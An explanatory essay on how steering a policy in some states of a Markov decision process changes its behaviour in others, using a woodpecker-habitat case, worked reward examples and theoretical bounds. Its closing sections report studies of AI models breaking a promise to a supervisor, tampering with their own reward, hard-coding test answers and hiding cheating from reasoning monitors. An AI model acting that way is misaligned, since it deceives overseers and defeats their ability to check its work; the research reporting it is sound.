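# How steering a policy in some states of a Markov decision process changes its behaviour in others

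## Policies, rewards and states the designer leaves unspecified

An agent that plans ahead chooses its action in one situation partly by what it expects to gain in later ones. Changing the rewards or rules in a few of those situations can therefore change the agent's best choice in others, including some that nobody considered when making the change. Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choice over time, make it possible to state exactly when this happens.

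A well-measured case comes from the pine forests of North Carolina. For about fifty years, US regulators read the Endangered Species Act of 1973 as forbidding landowners to damage the habitat of protected animals on their land. Owners could not legally fell pines where the red-cockaded woodpecker nested, though they could fell identical pines without woodpeckers. But the bird travels up to 15 miles to find a new home, and it prefers old trees. Under 1985 guidelines, an owner had to protect between 60 and 300 acres for each colony, and at 200 acres the lost timber was worth between $30,000 and $200,000. In *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, the economists Lueck and Michael (2003) asked whether owners near woodpeckers cut early to keep the birds from arriving.

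Their model has two periods. The timber is worth B_D. Cutting in the first period, before the trees reach their best age, costs the owner C_D. If the owner waits, there is a probability p that woodpeckers move in and the authorities notice them, and the owner then earns only B_A, from uses that suit the birds, such as raking pine straw. The owner does better to cut early when

B_D − C_D > (1 − p) B_D + p B_A, or equivalently p (B_D − B_A) > C_D.

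Without the rule, the owner loses nothing by waiting, so waiting is always better. Suppose that the rule is in place, the timber is worth 100, cutting early costs 10 and the pine straw is worth 20. The owner should then cut as soon as p exceeds one in eight.

Lueck and Michael then compared 1,199 privately owned plots that the US Forest Service had surveyed in 1984–85 and again in 1989–90. They estimated that a 50-year-old stand had a 44.1% chance of being felled between the surveys if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 50.9% chance if there were 171, the average in the Sandhills counties where the birds are densest. The number of colonies within 5 miles had no statistically significant effect, perhaps because some of those plots already held birds and their owners could not cut. The study was observational, and although they controlled for the age, species and productivity of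 each stand, something else about the Sandhills could account for part of the gap.

It also does not follow that the rule failed. It kept some of the pines where birds already lived standing, but Lueck and Michael could not estimate how many of those trees their owners would otherwise have felled, so they could not say whether the Act had, on balance, added or removed habitat on private land. The species has since recovered somewhat, from a low of 1,500 to 3,500 clusters in the 1960s to about 7,800 in 2020, according to States Newsroom's *Conservationists worry Endangered Species Act changes could threaten recovery efforts* (2026). Frank, Auffhammer and colleagues found in *The Cost of Species Protection* (2025) that the Act may have hurt the value of only a very small number of land parcels, so early cutting by forest owners in woodpecker country is a poor guide to the Act's general effects.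 The rule is no longer in force because the two responsible agencies withdrew the definition behind it, effective 14 September, in the Federal Register's *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act* (2026). The Justice Department was defending that decision in October, as Fortozo reported in *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* (2026).

### The parts of a Markov decision process

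The forest owner faces a small Markov decision process (MDP). Its states are the conditions the land can be in: mature pines without birds, mature pines with birds that the authorities know about, and cleared ground. Its actions are to cut and to wait. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP as a list of six parts, (S, A, R, P, γ, σ), and other authors use similar definitions. S is the set of states and A the set of actions. The reward function R(s, a) gives the immediate payoff from taking action a in state s. P(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′, for instance the probability that woodpeckers arrive while the owner waits. This probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there, which is what "Markov" means. The discount factor γ, which is at least 0 and less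 than 1, multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, so later rewards count for less. σ gives the probabilities of the possible starting states.

A policy, written π, is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state, including states the agent will never reach.

The state value V(s) is the expected discounted reward from state s onwards if the agent chooses optimally. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and choosing optimally afterwards. Each determines the other:

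Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′), summing over the next states s′,

V(s) = the largest Q(s, a) over all actions a.

Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines an optimal policy as one that maximises the expected sum of rewards. In an MDP, a policy that picks an action with the highest Q in every state does so. The two sides of the forest owner's inequality are in fact two action values for the same state, mature pines without birds: Q for cutting on the left, Q for waiting on the right. (The model has only two periods and leaves discounting out, so γ is 1.)

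The last piece of notation records where a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure μ is the expected discounted frequency with which the policy visits each state:

μ(s) = (1 − γ) × the expected sum of γ^(t−1) over all steps t at which the agent is in s.

The factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. With γ = 0.9, a state the agent visits only at the third step has an occupancy of 0.1 × 0.81, or 0.081. The same count for state-action pairs shows how often the policy takes each action in each state. Multiplying each of these frequencies by its reward and adding the results gives the policy's total score, so two policies with the same state-action occupancy earn the same under any reward function.

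### Steering and spillover

A designer can steer an agent by changing its rewards, its constraints or its permitted actions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a policy is optimal only relative to a reward function and a set of policies the agent may use, so changing either can change which policy is optimal. In one of its examples, an agent that can use the whole history of states and actions earns an expected reward of 1, while an agent that can use only the current state has an expected reward of at most 0.5.

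A state is specified if the designer has said what behaviour is wanted there, and unspecified otherwise. Banihashem and colleagues, for example, let the designer list the admissible actions in certain states. The woodpecker rule made occupied land a specified state and left empty land unspecified. Spillover is a change in the policy's action in an unspecified state, such as early cutting on empty land, caused by steering aimed at specified states.

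That definition needs a repair because a state can have more than one best action. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024) note in *Expectation Alignment* that a task may have several optimal policies. Where cutting and waiting are equally good, one planning program may return "cut" and another "wait". A designer who compared policies computed before and after the steering could then find a difference that the steering had not caused. The definition should therefore compare sets of best actions. Let A*(s) be the set of actions that share the highest Q in state s. The steering affects an unspecified state s if it changes A*(s).

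The invented figures for the forest owner show how this works in the state "mature pines without birds":

| Situation | Q for cutting | Q for waiting | Optimal actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 90 | 100 | wait |
| Rule, p = 0.05 | 90 | 96 | wait |
| Rule, p = 0.125 | 90 | 90 | cut, wait |
| Rule, p = 0.2 | 90 | 84 | cut |

At p = 0.05 the rule lowers the value of waiting but does not change the choice, so the state is unaffected. At p = 0.2 every optimising owner cuts. In the row between them, waiting is still optimal, but the state counts as affected because cutting is now equally good.

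The set of optimal actions in a state can also shrink. Suppose left and right were equally good before the steering and only left is best after it. Only an agent that sometimes went right has to change. Whether this should count as a change depends on the purpose. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025), which covers rewriting rewards to help an agent learn, requires only that any policy optimal under the new rewards was already optimal under the old ones. That requirement allows the loss of the right turn but not the new option to cut early. The definition used here counts both losses and gains, because the designer wants to know everywhere behaviour might change.

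Comparing A*(s) state by state also assumes exact optimisation, which real agents only approximate. Banihashem and colleagues allow for this by supposing that the agent may pick any deterministic policy whose score is less than a small ε below the best. Since the score depends only on the states a policy visits, such a policy can do anything in a state it never reaches. Comparing A*(s) does not leave unvisited states open in this way, but it describes an ideal agent. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so its behaviour can change in a state where A*(s) has stayed the same.

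### Actions, visits and the world

A policy's actions, how often it visits each state and the state of the world can each change without the other two. People who worry about unintended consequences often conflate these changes.

- A changed action alone: a delivery robot's plan for a corridor it never enters switches from turning left to turning right.
- A changed frequency of visits alone: after its owner puts a penalty on using the front door, the robot passes through the back hall twice as often, where it drives straight on as it always did and disturbs nothing.
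- A changed world alone: a self-driving car on its usual route, at its usual speed, splashes a pedestrian from a puddle.

The puddle example comes from *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, which uses "negative side effects" for undesired effects of an agent's actions that occur on top of the intended ones. These are effects on the agent's surroundings that its reward function leaves out, and a single policy can produce them without any steering. Driving fast through the puddle, for instance, is optimal for a car that minimises travel time. Spillover and visitation change, by contrast, are differences between the policy before steering and the policy after it. They therefore need different remedies. A penalty on changes to the environment might stop the splashing, but the policy could still shift in unspecified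 states as long as the shift did not affect the surroundings.

Admittedly, the robot reaches the back hall more often because its action changed elsewhere, at the fork before the front door, where the owner wanted the change. The distinction applies state by state, and the occupancy measure shows when a state is visited more often even though the policy in that state is unchanged.

The three are easy to confuse because they often occur together. In North Carolina, owners of empty land switched from waiting to cutting, which is spillover. More land therefore entered the cleared state, and sooner, which is a visitation change. This also left less old pine for woodpeckers to move into. Lueck and Michael estimate that the habitat lost between 1984 and 1990 could have supported 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions.

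### Two reasons for saying nothing

A designer may leave a state unspecified because it does not matter what the agent does there. For example, someone who penalises a warehouse robot for crossing a walkway while people are on it may not care which aisle the robot waits in. A designer may also leave a state unspecified because the agent already behaves well there and the designer sees no reason for that to change. In the terms that Banihashem and colleagues use, the first designer would accept every action in the unspecified state as admissible, while the second would accept only the existing action. The reward function does not distinguish the two cases, but every spillover is unwanted only in the second.

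Mechergui and Sreedharan represent a person's expectations of a robot as limits on occupancy, each consisting of a set of states, a relation such as "equal to" or "greater than", and a number. For example, the expectation that the robot is never on the table requires the occupancy of that state to equal zero. The person may not mention this expectation because they mistakenly believe the robot cannot jump that high. Since these limits concern visits, the robot can violate one by visiting a state more often, even if its action there stays the same.

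The evidence suggests that the silence in the woodpecker case was of the second kind. The 1985 recovery plan set a goal of about 500 colonies for each of a dozen populations, and the Sandhills had 371 active colonies in 1990, so the government needed empty stands to grow old and fill with woodpeckers. In 1995 it introduced Safe Harbor agreements, which would have been of little use to an agency indifferent to what happened on empty land. Under these agreements, according to States Newsroom, an owner undertakes to maintain the number of woodpeckers already on the land, and any new arrivals bring no further restrictions. In the model, this makes B_A equal to B_D for newcomers, which removes the owner's reason to cut early.

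A spillover may also be harmless, as when the warehouse robot moves from one aisle to another, or even welcome. Suppose an owner short of cash would gain 5 by cutting at once, so that cutting is worth 105 and waiting is worth 100. Instead of imposing a ban, the government pays owners who host woodpeckers enough to make occupied land worth 130. If the chance of birds arriving is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 130 = 106, so the owner leaves the trees standing. The payment applies only to occupied land, but it again changes behaviour on empty land, this time in the birds' favour.

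## How a reward change in one state alters choices in another

Owners of empty pine land felled trees early because a rule about occupied land had lowered the value of waiting. The same thing can happen in any MDP, and one equation describes how. Putting the formula for Q inside the formula for V gives the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

V(s) = the largest value, over all actions a, of R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) V(s′).

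Each state has its own equation of this form, and the state values solve all the equations together. Suppose a designer edits the rewards in one state, A. Those rewards appear only in the equation for V(A). The equation for any other state contains that state's own rewards, which the designer didn't change, and the values of the states that can come next. The edit can therefore affect other states only through V(A).

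We can check this by replacing A with an exit that gives the agent a reward of V(A) on arrival and ends the episode. Reaching the exit is worth as much to the agent as reaching A was, so every other state keeps its value and its best actions. Therefore, two edits that give A the same value have the same effect on the other states, and an edit that leaves V(A) unchanged has no effect on them.

The effect spreads backwards to states from which the agent can reach A. If an action in state S can lead to A, then V(A) is part of that action's Q, so a change in V(A) can change V(S). This can in turn change the values of states that lead to S, and so on. A state from which the agent cannot reach A keeps its value and its best actions, however large the reward change. For example, a robot that has gone through a one-way door has no reason to change its plans when the designer changes the rewards on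 the side it left.

The influence also weakens with distance. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, write the value of a state under a fixed policy as a sum of later rewards, in which a reward n steps ahead has a weight of γ^n times the probability of reaching it. Suppose A is ten steps away and the agent is sure to get there. With a discount factor of 0.9, a change of 1 in V(A) changes the value of setting out for A by 0.9^10, or 0.35. With a discount factor of 0.99, it changes that value by 0.90, so the same change has much more effect at a distance when the agent gives more weight to later rewards. If the agent has only an even chance of getting to A, both figures halve. Even a small effect can change the agent's choice if two actions were almost equally good.

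Loops amplify the effect of a reward change. If the agent can stay in A and collect the edited reward at every step, raising that reward by 1 adds 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10, to V(A) when γ is 0.9.

### A penalty and a bonus

A small invented example shows both the intended and unintended effects of an edit. The discount factor is 0.9. In state S, the agent can go left to A or right to B, with no immediate reward for either move. In A, it can choose "fast" for a reward of 10 or "careful" for a reward of 6. In B, it receives a reward of 8. The episode ends after any of these rewards. At S, going left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and going right is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, so the agent goes left and then chooses "fast".

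To encourage careful work, the designer cuts the reward for "fast" from 10 to 5. The agent would now be careful in A, but V(A) has fallen from 10 to 6. Going left from S is therefore worth only 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, while going right is still worth 7.2, so the agent goes to B and never visits A.

The designer could easily mistake this for success, because the agent works carefully when placed in A, and the logs of runs from S contain no fast work. Those logs contain no careful work either, but the designer would have to count the careful jobs to notice. A different penalty on "fast" would not help. To make "careful" the best action in A, the penalty must reduce the value of "fast" to 6 or less. V(A) is then 6, which is too low for the agent to choose A from S. A penalty of 3 would be even worse. "Fast" would be worth 7 and remain the best action in A, but going left would be worth only 6.3, so the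 agent would go to B without having learned to be careful anywhere.

Suppose the designer instead leaves the reward for "fast" at 10 and raises the reward for "careful" to 10.1. The agent now chooses "careful" in A. Going left from S is worth 9.09, so the agent's choice in S doesn't change. In another state, C, the agent can either go to A, again with no immediate reward, or take 9.05 at once and end the episode. The change raises the value of going to A from 9 to 9.09, so the agent switches from taking the 9.05 to going to A.

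| | Original rewards | Penalty: "fast" pays 5 | Bonus: "careful" pays 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V(A) | 10 | 6 | 10.1 |
| Best action in A | fast | careful | careful |
| At S: left / right | 9 / 7.2 | 5.4 / 7.2 | 9.09 / 7.2 |
| Best action at S | left | right | left |
| At C: go to A / take 9.05 | 9 / 9.05 | 5.4 / 9.05 | 9.09 / 9.05 |
| Best action at C | take 9.05 | take 9.05 | go to A |

If a penalty in state A changes the choices made in other states, it steers them away from A, and a bonus steers them towards it. This holds beyond the example because the value of any plan is the reward it collects before reaching A, plus V(A) times the discounted probability of getting there. A cut in V(A) most reduces the value of plans that reach A soon and with high probability, so an optimiser that changes its plan after a penalty must switch to one that reaches A later or less often. After a bonus,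 it must do the reverse. The designer can therefore predict the direction of any spillover without knowing whether one will occur. The ban on felling led forest owners to avoid the state "pines with birds", while the imagined payment to owners who hosted woodpeckers led them to seek it.

The same rule explains a fault in imitation learning, in which an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, tests for this fault in an MDP with three states. The agent can alternate between two of them until time runs out, or move to the third and end the episode early. It should keep going if every step gives a reward of +1, and stop at once if every step gives −1. Many imitation learning programs wrongly assign the final state a value of zero, so the sign of the other rewards determines whether the agent continues or stops, regardless of what the expert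 did. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) describes how this happens in programs that reward an agent for resembling the expert. One common reward formula is always positive, so it acts as a survival bonus. Another is always negative, and agents trained on it tend to finish early to avoid further penalties instead of copying the expert.

### Treating a means as an end

A bonus can also attract an agent so strongly that it never leaves. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, demonstrate this with a model of three states:

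- the common state, with a reward of 0;
- the instrumental goal, a means to an end, with a reward of −1;
- the terminal goal, the end itself, with a large reward M.

The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". In the common state, "move" takes it to the instrumental goal with a small probability ε and otherwise leaves it where it is. From the instrumental goal, "move" takes it to the terminal goal. "Stay" leaves the agent where it is in both of these states. From the terminal goal, either action returns it to the common state. The agent maximises its long-run average reward per step, without discounting.

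The best policy is to always move. The agent then spends a fraction ε/(1 + 2ε) of its time at each of the two goals and earns an average of ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε) per step, which is 0.97 when M is 100 and ε is 0.01.

Now suppose the designer wants to encourage progress and changes the reward at the instrumental goal from −1 to M/20, which is 5 here. Under the new rewards, always moving earns an average of 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent therefore goes to the instrumental goal and stays there, which earns −1 per step under the original rewards, the worst possible result.

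Writing r̂ for the edited rewards and numbering the states from 1 to 3 in the order above, Marklund and colleagues prove that the agent gets stuck whenever

r̂(2) > r̂(1) and r̂(2) > (r̂(1) + ε r̂(3)) / (1 + ε).

With the figures used here, any reward above 0.99 at the instrumental goal is enough, and 0.99 is less than a hundredth of the reward at the terminal goal. Such a small reward is enough because the agent can collect it at every step, whereas after each visit to the terminal goal it waits about 100 steps in the common state for another chance. If ε were above 1/19, the agent would get back to the terminal goal often enough that a bonus of M/20 would do no harm.

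Their main theorem covers designers who confuse a state's reward with its value. It assumes that the edited reward is, up to scale and a constant, (1 − β) times the true reward plus β times the value. Rewards are not discounted, so a state's value is the expected total by which future rewards exceed the long-run average. However small β is, the agent gets stuck if M is large enough and ε small enough. According to the proof, ε < β/3 and M > 9/β² are enough. If β = 0.1, that means ε < 1/30 and M > 900.

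The bad reward can be learned from people's preferences rather than written by hand. A common way to learn rewards is to show people pairs of short clips of behaviour, ask which they prefer, and fit a reward function on the assumption that they judge only what happens within each clip. But people also prefer clips that end in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues show that if people choose in this way between single steps from the same starting state, and the data are unlimited, the fitted reward is the value function plus a constant. In the three-state model with ε at 0.01, an agent with this reward gets stuck once M exceeds about 1.01.

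It is tempting to call this a case of spillover, but the definitions give a different answer:

| State | Best action before | Best action after | Share of time before | Share of time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | move | move | 98% | 0% |
| Instrumental goal | move | stay | 1% | 100% |
| Terminal goal | either | either | 1% | 0% |

The best action changes only at the instrumental goal, the state whose reward the designer edited. The designer wanted the agent to move on from there, so the steering failed in a specified state. The agent would still move if it were in the common state, and its action at the terminal goal makes no difference, but it stops visiting both states. This visitation change accounts for the whole loss, because the designer cared about visits to the terminal goal. A designer who checked only for changed actions in unspecified states would find nothing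 wrong.

Adding a single action can also produce spillover. Suppose the agent could take a bypass from the common state that leads straight to the terminal goal with probability 0.01 and avoids the penalty at the instrumental goal. Under the original rewards, the agent takes the bypass because it yields 0.99 per step, compared with 0.97 for the ordinary route. When the reward at the instrumental goal is raised to 5, the agent switches to the ordinary route. Its action in the common state changes even though the designer did not change the reward there.

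Something similar happened in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must climb a ladder on the way to a key. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent that climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely. Other researchers had trained it on a reward function learned from human feedback. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever the best states are hard to revisit and an intermediate state with high value but low reward is easy to revisit. Their theorem covers only the three-state model, and they acknowledge that learned rewards in real settings are unlikely to be an exact blend of reward and value.

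### Agents that do not replan

All of these results assume an agent that plans ahead and optimises fully. When V(A) changes, it immediately recalculates the value of every action that leads to A. Many learning agents, such as model-free ones, do not do this. A model-free agent stores an estimate of how good each state or action is and adjusts it only through experience. Russek and colleagues point out that after a distant reward changes, such an agent must generally travel from its starting point to the changed state before its earlier choices can improve. A model-based agent, which has learned the transitions and rewards and uses them to plan, can adjust those choices without making the trip.

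In the example with the penalty, a model-free agent at S would at first keep turning left. Suppose it has already learned that A is now worth 6, and that after each trip it moves its estimate for "left" a tenth of the way towards the new value of 5.4. The estimate starts at 9 and falls below 7.2 on the seventh trip, when the agent switches to B, so the spillover is the same but happens later. At C, the bonus might have no effect, because the agent has been taking the option worth 9.05 and will discover that A has improved only if it sometimes goes there.

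Planning does not guarantee a quick response either. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, using two goals, T1 with a reward of 4 and T2 with a reward of 2. After the agents had learned to head for T1 from most places, the researchers cut its reward to 1. They then let the agents gather experience only in a small zone around T1, which an agent cannot leave once it has entered. An optimal agent would now head for T2 from almost everywhere outside the zone.

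One simple planner adapted to the change. It stored its predictions in a table and kept updating the values of states chosen at random from the whole map. Two planners with very similar designs failed. One updated only the value of the state it was in, so the cut never affected values outside the zone. The other predicted two steps ahead, and its predictions still reflected the old policy. Both wandered back and forth and mostly earned nothing, less than a model-free agent that kept going to T1 for its reduced reward. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two agents that learn a model of their surroundings with neural networks, also failed to adapt. Using an earlier version of the test, *The LoCA Regret* (2020) had found that MuZero, known for its skill at Atari games, fell well short of ideal planning.

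In the later *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), modified versions of PlaNet and Dreamer adapted to the local change, while the regular versions still failed. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) concludes from this line of work that an agent that learns a model and searches with it will not necessarily revise the right predictions. However, the test is deliberately harsh because it denies the agents fresh experience of most of the map. All the simple planners found the new best policy once Wan and colleagues let them start from anywhere again. An agent retrained in every state should therefore show much more of the predicted spillover than one retrained only where the rewards changed.

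People also have to revise their choices in one state when rewards change in another. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning* (Momennejad, Otto and colleagues, 2018), 24 volunteers played a thief who chooses first between two rooms and then between two cash registers. After the volunteers had learned the layout, the researchers changed the money in the registers, let them play only the second stage, and then asked them to make the first choice again. Brain scans showed that volunteers who reactivated the earlier stage more during rest periods were more likely to revise that choice. The researchers took the idea from prioritised sweeping, a planning algorithm that responds to a surprise in one state by first updating the states that lead to it, so that changes spread backward as they do through the Bellman equation.

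### Whether trained agents pursue reward

A more basic objection is that trained agents may not be trying to get reward at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward strengthens whatever patterns of thought and action came before it during training. An agent rewarded for putting away rubbish will probably come to care about rubbish, since it was thinking about rubbish when the reward arrived. Turner grants that in value iteration, the textbook procedure for solving the Bellman equation, a large reward far away "ripples back" to the present. But he argues that if people learned that way, the pleasure of cocaine on the other side of the world would oblige them to travel there and take it. The theorems that guarantee an optimal policy assume the agent explores far more than any sensible agent would. He has since added that the essay concerns model-free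 policy gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that turned out well.

If Turner is right, a designer cannot assume that an agent will look at new rewards and work out the consequences, but spillover does not depend on the agent doing so. Suppose that, after the penalty on "fast" is added, a policy-gradient agent starts in S and sometimes goes left and sometimes right. Going left now earns a reward of at most 6, while going right earns 8. Training will gradually make the agent go right more often, even if it has no concept of reward. The objection does undermine the prediction that this change will occur without further training, or in an agent that has stopped trying the alternative.

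Other replies dispute the objection itself. In the discussion below the essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote that an agent that understands the world well will score higher by choosing whatever it expects to bring reward than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expects training to favour reward-seeking. Turner answered that selection for a quantity need not produce something that pursues it. Evolution selected for the spread of genes, yet people use contraception. A contributor to *when is reward ever the optimization target* argued that a model-free method can produce a planner. For example, an agent that learns to change its behaviour after five failures in a row may, in effect, be calculating the probability that its environment has changed and choosing the action with the highest expected reward.

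In *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (2025), Turner writes that he now thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models have already read about reward before reinforcement learning begins. He still does not expect reward to become their main goal. He says that a model that writes the expected answers to a test into its code is exploiting a badly specified task rather than seeking the reward signal. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, step by step, into altering its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

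Newer evidence favours Christiano, at least for some models. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed a model's beliefs about its rewards by training two copies of it on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the program that grades the model favoured finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership favoured honesty. In the other set, these preferences were swapped. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, which it needed to finish a coding task. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from a training run without safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader favoured finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader favoured honesty. At an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

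No grader had rewarded either copy for its new behaviour, so the late checkpoint was acting on its beliefs about reward, much as a planner would. Reinforcement learning seems to have strengthened this tendency, which makes the Bellman argument a better guide to heavily trained models than Turner's original essay suggests. Højmark and colleagues found the same trend on a second honesty test and, on average, in choices of coding style. But in all of these tests the belief was about the reward for the choice the model was making, whereas at S the changed reward comes one step later.

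A middle position is that a model will pursue something close to reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should find this at least as plausible. For example, an agent at S might care about having its work accepted. If the designer cut the reward for "fast" but still accepted fast work, that agent would have no reason of its own to turn right, and would do so only if further training changed its habits.

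## Predicting which unspecified states will change

The direction of a spillover is easy to predict, but whether one happens depends on how much the action values change and how far apart they were initially. Values change gradually as rewards change, but the optimal action stays the same until another action's value overtakes it. In state S from the earlier example, the agent can go left to A, where it does "fast" or "careful" work, or right to B. If the designer gradually lowers the reward for "fast" from 10, the value of going left falls by 0.9 for each unit, but the agent keeps going left while the reward is above 8. Both directions are worth 7.2 when the reward is 8, and the agent always goes right once it drops to 7.99.

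### A test based on action gaps

How far can a value move? Let δ be the largest change in any single reward and D the largest resulting change in any Q. In the formula for Q, the immediate reward moves by at most δ. The value of the next state, which counts γ times, is the largest Q there, so it moves by at most D. Therefore D ≤ δ + γD, which gives

D ≤ δ / (1 − γ).

Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, gives this proof and describes the result as standard. It leads directly to a test. At worst, the Q of the best action in a state falls by δ/(1 − γ) while the Q of the second-best rises by the same amount. The best action therefore cannot change in any state where

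action gap > 2δ / (1 − γ).

In the example, the designer cut the reward for "fast" by 5 and γ is 0.9, so the bound on the change in Q is 50 and the test requires a gap of more than 100. The gap at S is 1.8. The value of going left falls by only 3.6, so the bound is correct but too loose to be useful. No value in the example is above 10, so no state could pass the test. Since the designer only cut a reward, no Q can rise and a gap of 50 would be enough, but no state could pass that test either.

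The bound is loose because it allows for an agent that collects the changed reward at every step forever. This is accurate for an agent that can stay in A, but from S the agent can collect the reward only once, one step later. A commenter on the blog post *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* calls "horrible" a guarantee that uses the same factor to bound how much an agent can lose by optimising slightly wrong rewards.

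A designer who knows the transitions can do better. Lecarpentier, Abel and colleagues (2020), in *Lipschitz Lifelong Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to reuse what an agent had learned in one task when it started another, so they worked out a separate bound d(s, a) for each state and action. If only the rewards differ, it solves

d(s, a) = |change in R(s, a)| + γ Σ P(s, a, s′) × the largest d(s′, a′) over all a′.

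At S, this gives 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for going left and 0 for going right. A gap of more than 4.5 would now rule out a change, but the actual gap is 1.8, and S does change. States from which the agent cannot reach A get a bound of 0, so the designer can rule them out immediately. The test still flags some states that do not change. In state C, where the agent preferred a sure 9.05 to going to A for 9, the gap is only 0.05, so the test flags C. But C does not change, because the penalty makes A worse and the agent at C was already avoiding it.

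A quicker estimate is the amount the agent would lose if it kept its old policy. That policy goes left from S and chooses "fast", so it would lose 0.9 × 5, or 4.5. This overstates the true fall of 3.6 because the agent switches to "careful" at A and earns 6 instead of 5. The estimate can overstate a loss or understate a gain, but never the reverse, because the agent can always keep its old policy. It is therefore more dangerous for bonuses. When the designer raised the reward for "careful" from 6 to 10.1, the old policy would have gained nothing because it never chose "careful", so a designer relying on this estimate would have missed the switch at C.

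### Ties between actions

Xu's main subject is what happens when the action gap is zero. He considers the map from reward functions to optimal policies and asks where it is continuous, meaning that small enough changes in reward produce only small changes in policy. He proves the following:

- The map is continuous at a reward function if every state has a single best action under it and under all reward functions close to it. When the numbers of states and actions are finite, a small enough edit then changes no action at all, as the gap test also implies.
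- If two or more actions tie in some state and the agent picks one of them, the map is discontinuous. An edit as small as one likes can make another of the tied actions the only best one.
- Randomising does not help. If the agent chooses equally among m tied actions, a tiny edit can shift (m − 1)/m of the probability onto one of them. With two actions, that is half.

To prove discontinuity, Xu adds a small amount ε to the Q-value of one tied action and solves the Bellman equation for rewards that produce the new values. These rewards differ from the old ones by at most (1 + γ)ε. A tiny edit can break a tie among the best actions, but it cannot make a clearly worse action optimal.

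Exact ties are rare when rewards are arbitrary numbers, but Xu argues that they are common in language models trained to reason, because a reward that depends only on the final answer makes every route to that answer equally good. Near ties matter almost as much in practice, as the switch at C showed.

Entropy regularisation removes the jumps. It adds a bonus to the reward at each step, equal to a constant α times the entropy of the agent's choice, which is highest when all actions are equally likely. The best policy is then unique and gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q/α), where Q includes future bonuses. Xu proves that, in any state, the share of probability that moves from some actions to others is at most

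δ / (2α(1 − γ)).

With α = 1, lowering the reward for "fast" from 8.01 to 7.99 reduces the probability of going left from S by only 0.4 percentage points. But the full penalty, which lowers the reward from 10 to 5, still cuts that probability from 86% to 18%, so continuity does not prevent spillover. The guarantee is also as loose as the bound on Q that it comes from. For a reward change of 5, it limits the shift in probability to 25, although the largest possible shift is 1, so it is informative only for changes below 0.2. Small shifts can also now occur in almost every state from which the agent can reach A, including many where a strict optimiser would have changed nothing.

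Randomness also reduces reward. With α = 1 and the original rewards, the agent at S earns 8.69 on average instead of 9, and after the penalty it still chooses "fast" on 27% of its visits to A. Xu adds that a language model trained this way may be less decisive and may give some probability to flawed answers that score almost as well as good ones. Müller and Cayci (2024) prove in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* that the loss of reward decreases exponentially in 1/α, where earlier results had shown only that it was at most proportional to α. At S, the loss is 0.31 when α is 1, 0.05 when α is 0.5 and 0.001 when α is 0.25. However, a smaller α makes the changes near a tie steeper again.

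### Xu's evidence from language models

Xu tested how sensitive a real model is to its rewards by training versions of Qwen2.5-VL-72B-Instruct, a vision-language model, on safety, human-values and general prompts, with a separate reward model for each class. Model-1 and Model-2 had the same prompts in the same proportions, but Model-2 used a slightly modified safety reward model. Model-3 used the same reward models as Model-1, but Xu removed about 200 prompts that human annotators had found hard to classify as unsafe or normal. Xu reports that Model-2 and Model-3 each differed greatly from Model-1 on safety and human-values benchmarks outside the training data.

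This is weak evidence for the theorem. Xu does not report how much the modified reward model's scores changed, so we cannot compare the size of the cause with that of the effect. Xu trained only one model per condition and notes that noise in training can make repeated runs differ. Training Model-1 again with the same setup would have shown by how much. The training also included a small penalty for departing from the original model. In theory, such a penalty makes the best policy unique and continuous in the rewards, much as an entropy bonus does, so even a large difference here would be a steep but continuous change rather than the jump in the theorem.

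The rest of Xu's evidence comes from reinterpreting other people's experiments. For example, Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to reason by rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on maths problems rose from 13.6% to 28.4%, while the share of answers that met all the user's constraints fell from about 16% to 10.5%. Baker and colleagues penalised an OpenAI model when its written reasoning revealed that it was cheating on coding tasks, and it learned to cheat without revealing it. Xu reads this as a jump between two strategies that earned similar rewards, but he grants that the size of the reward change is unknown.

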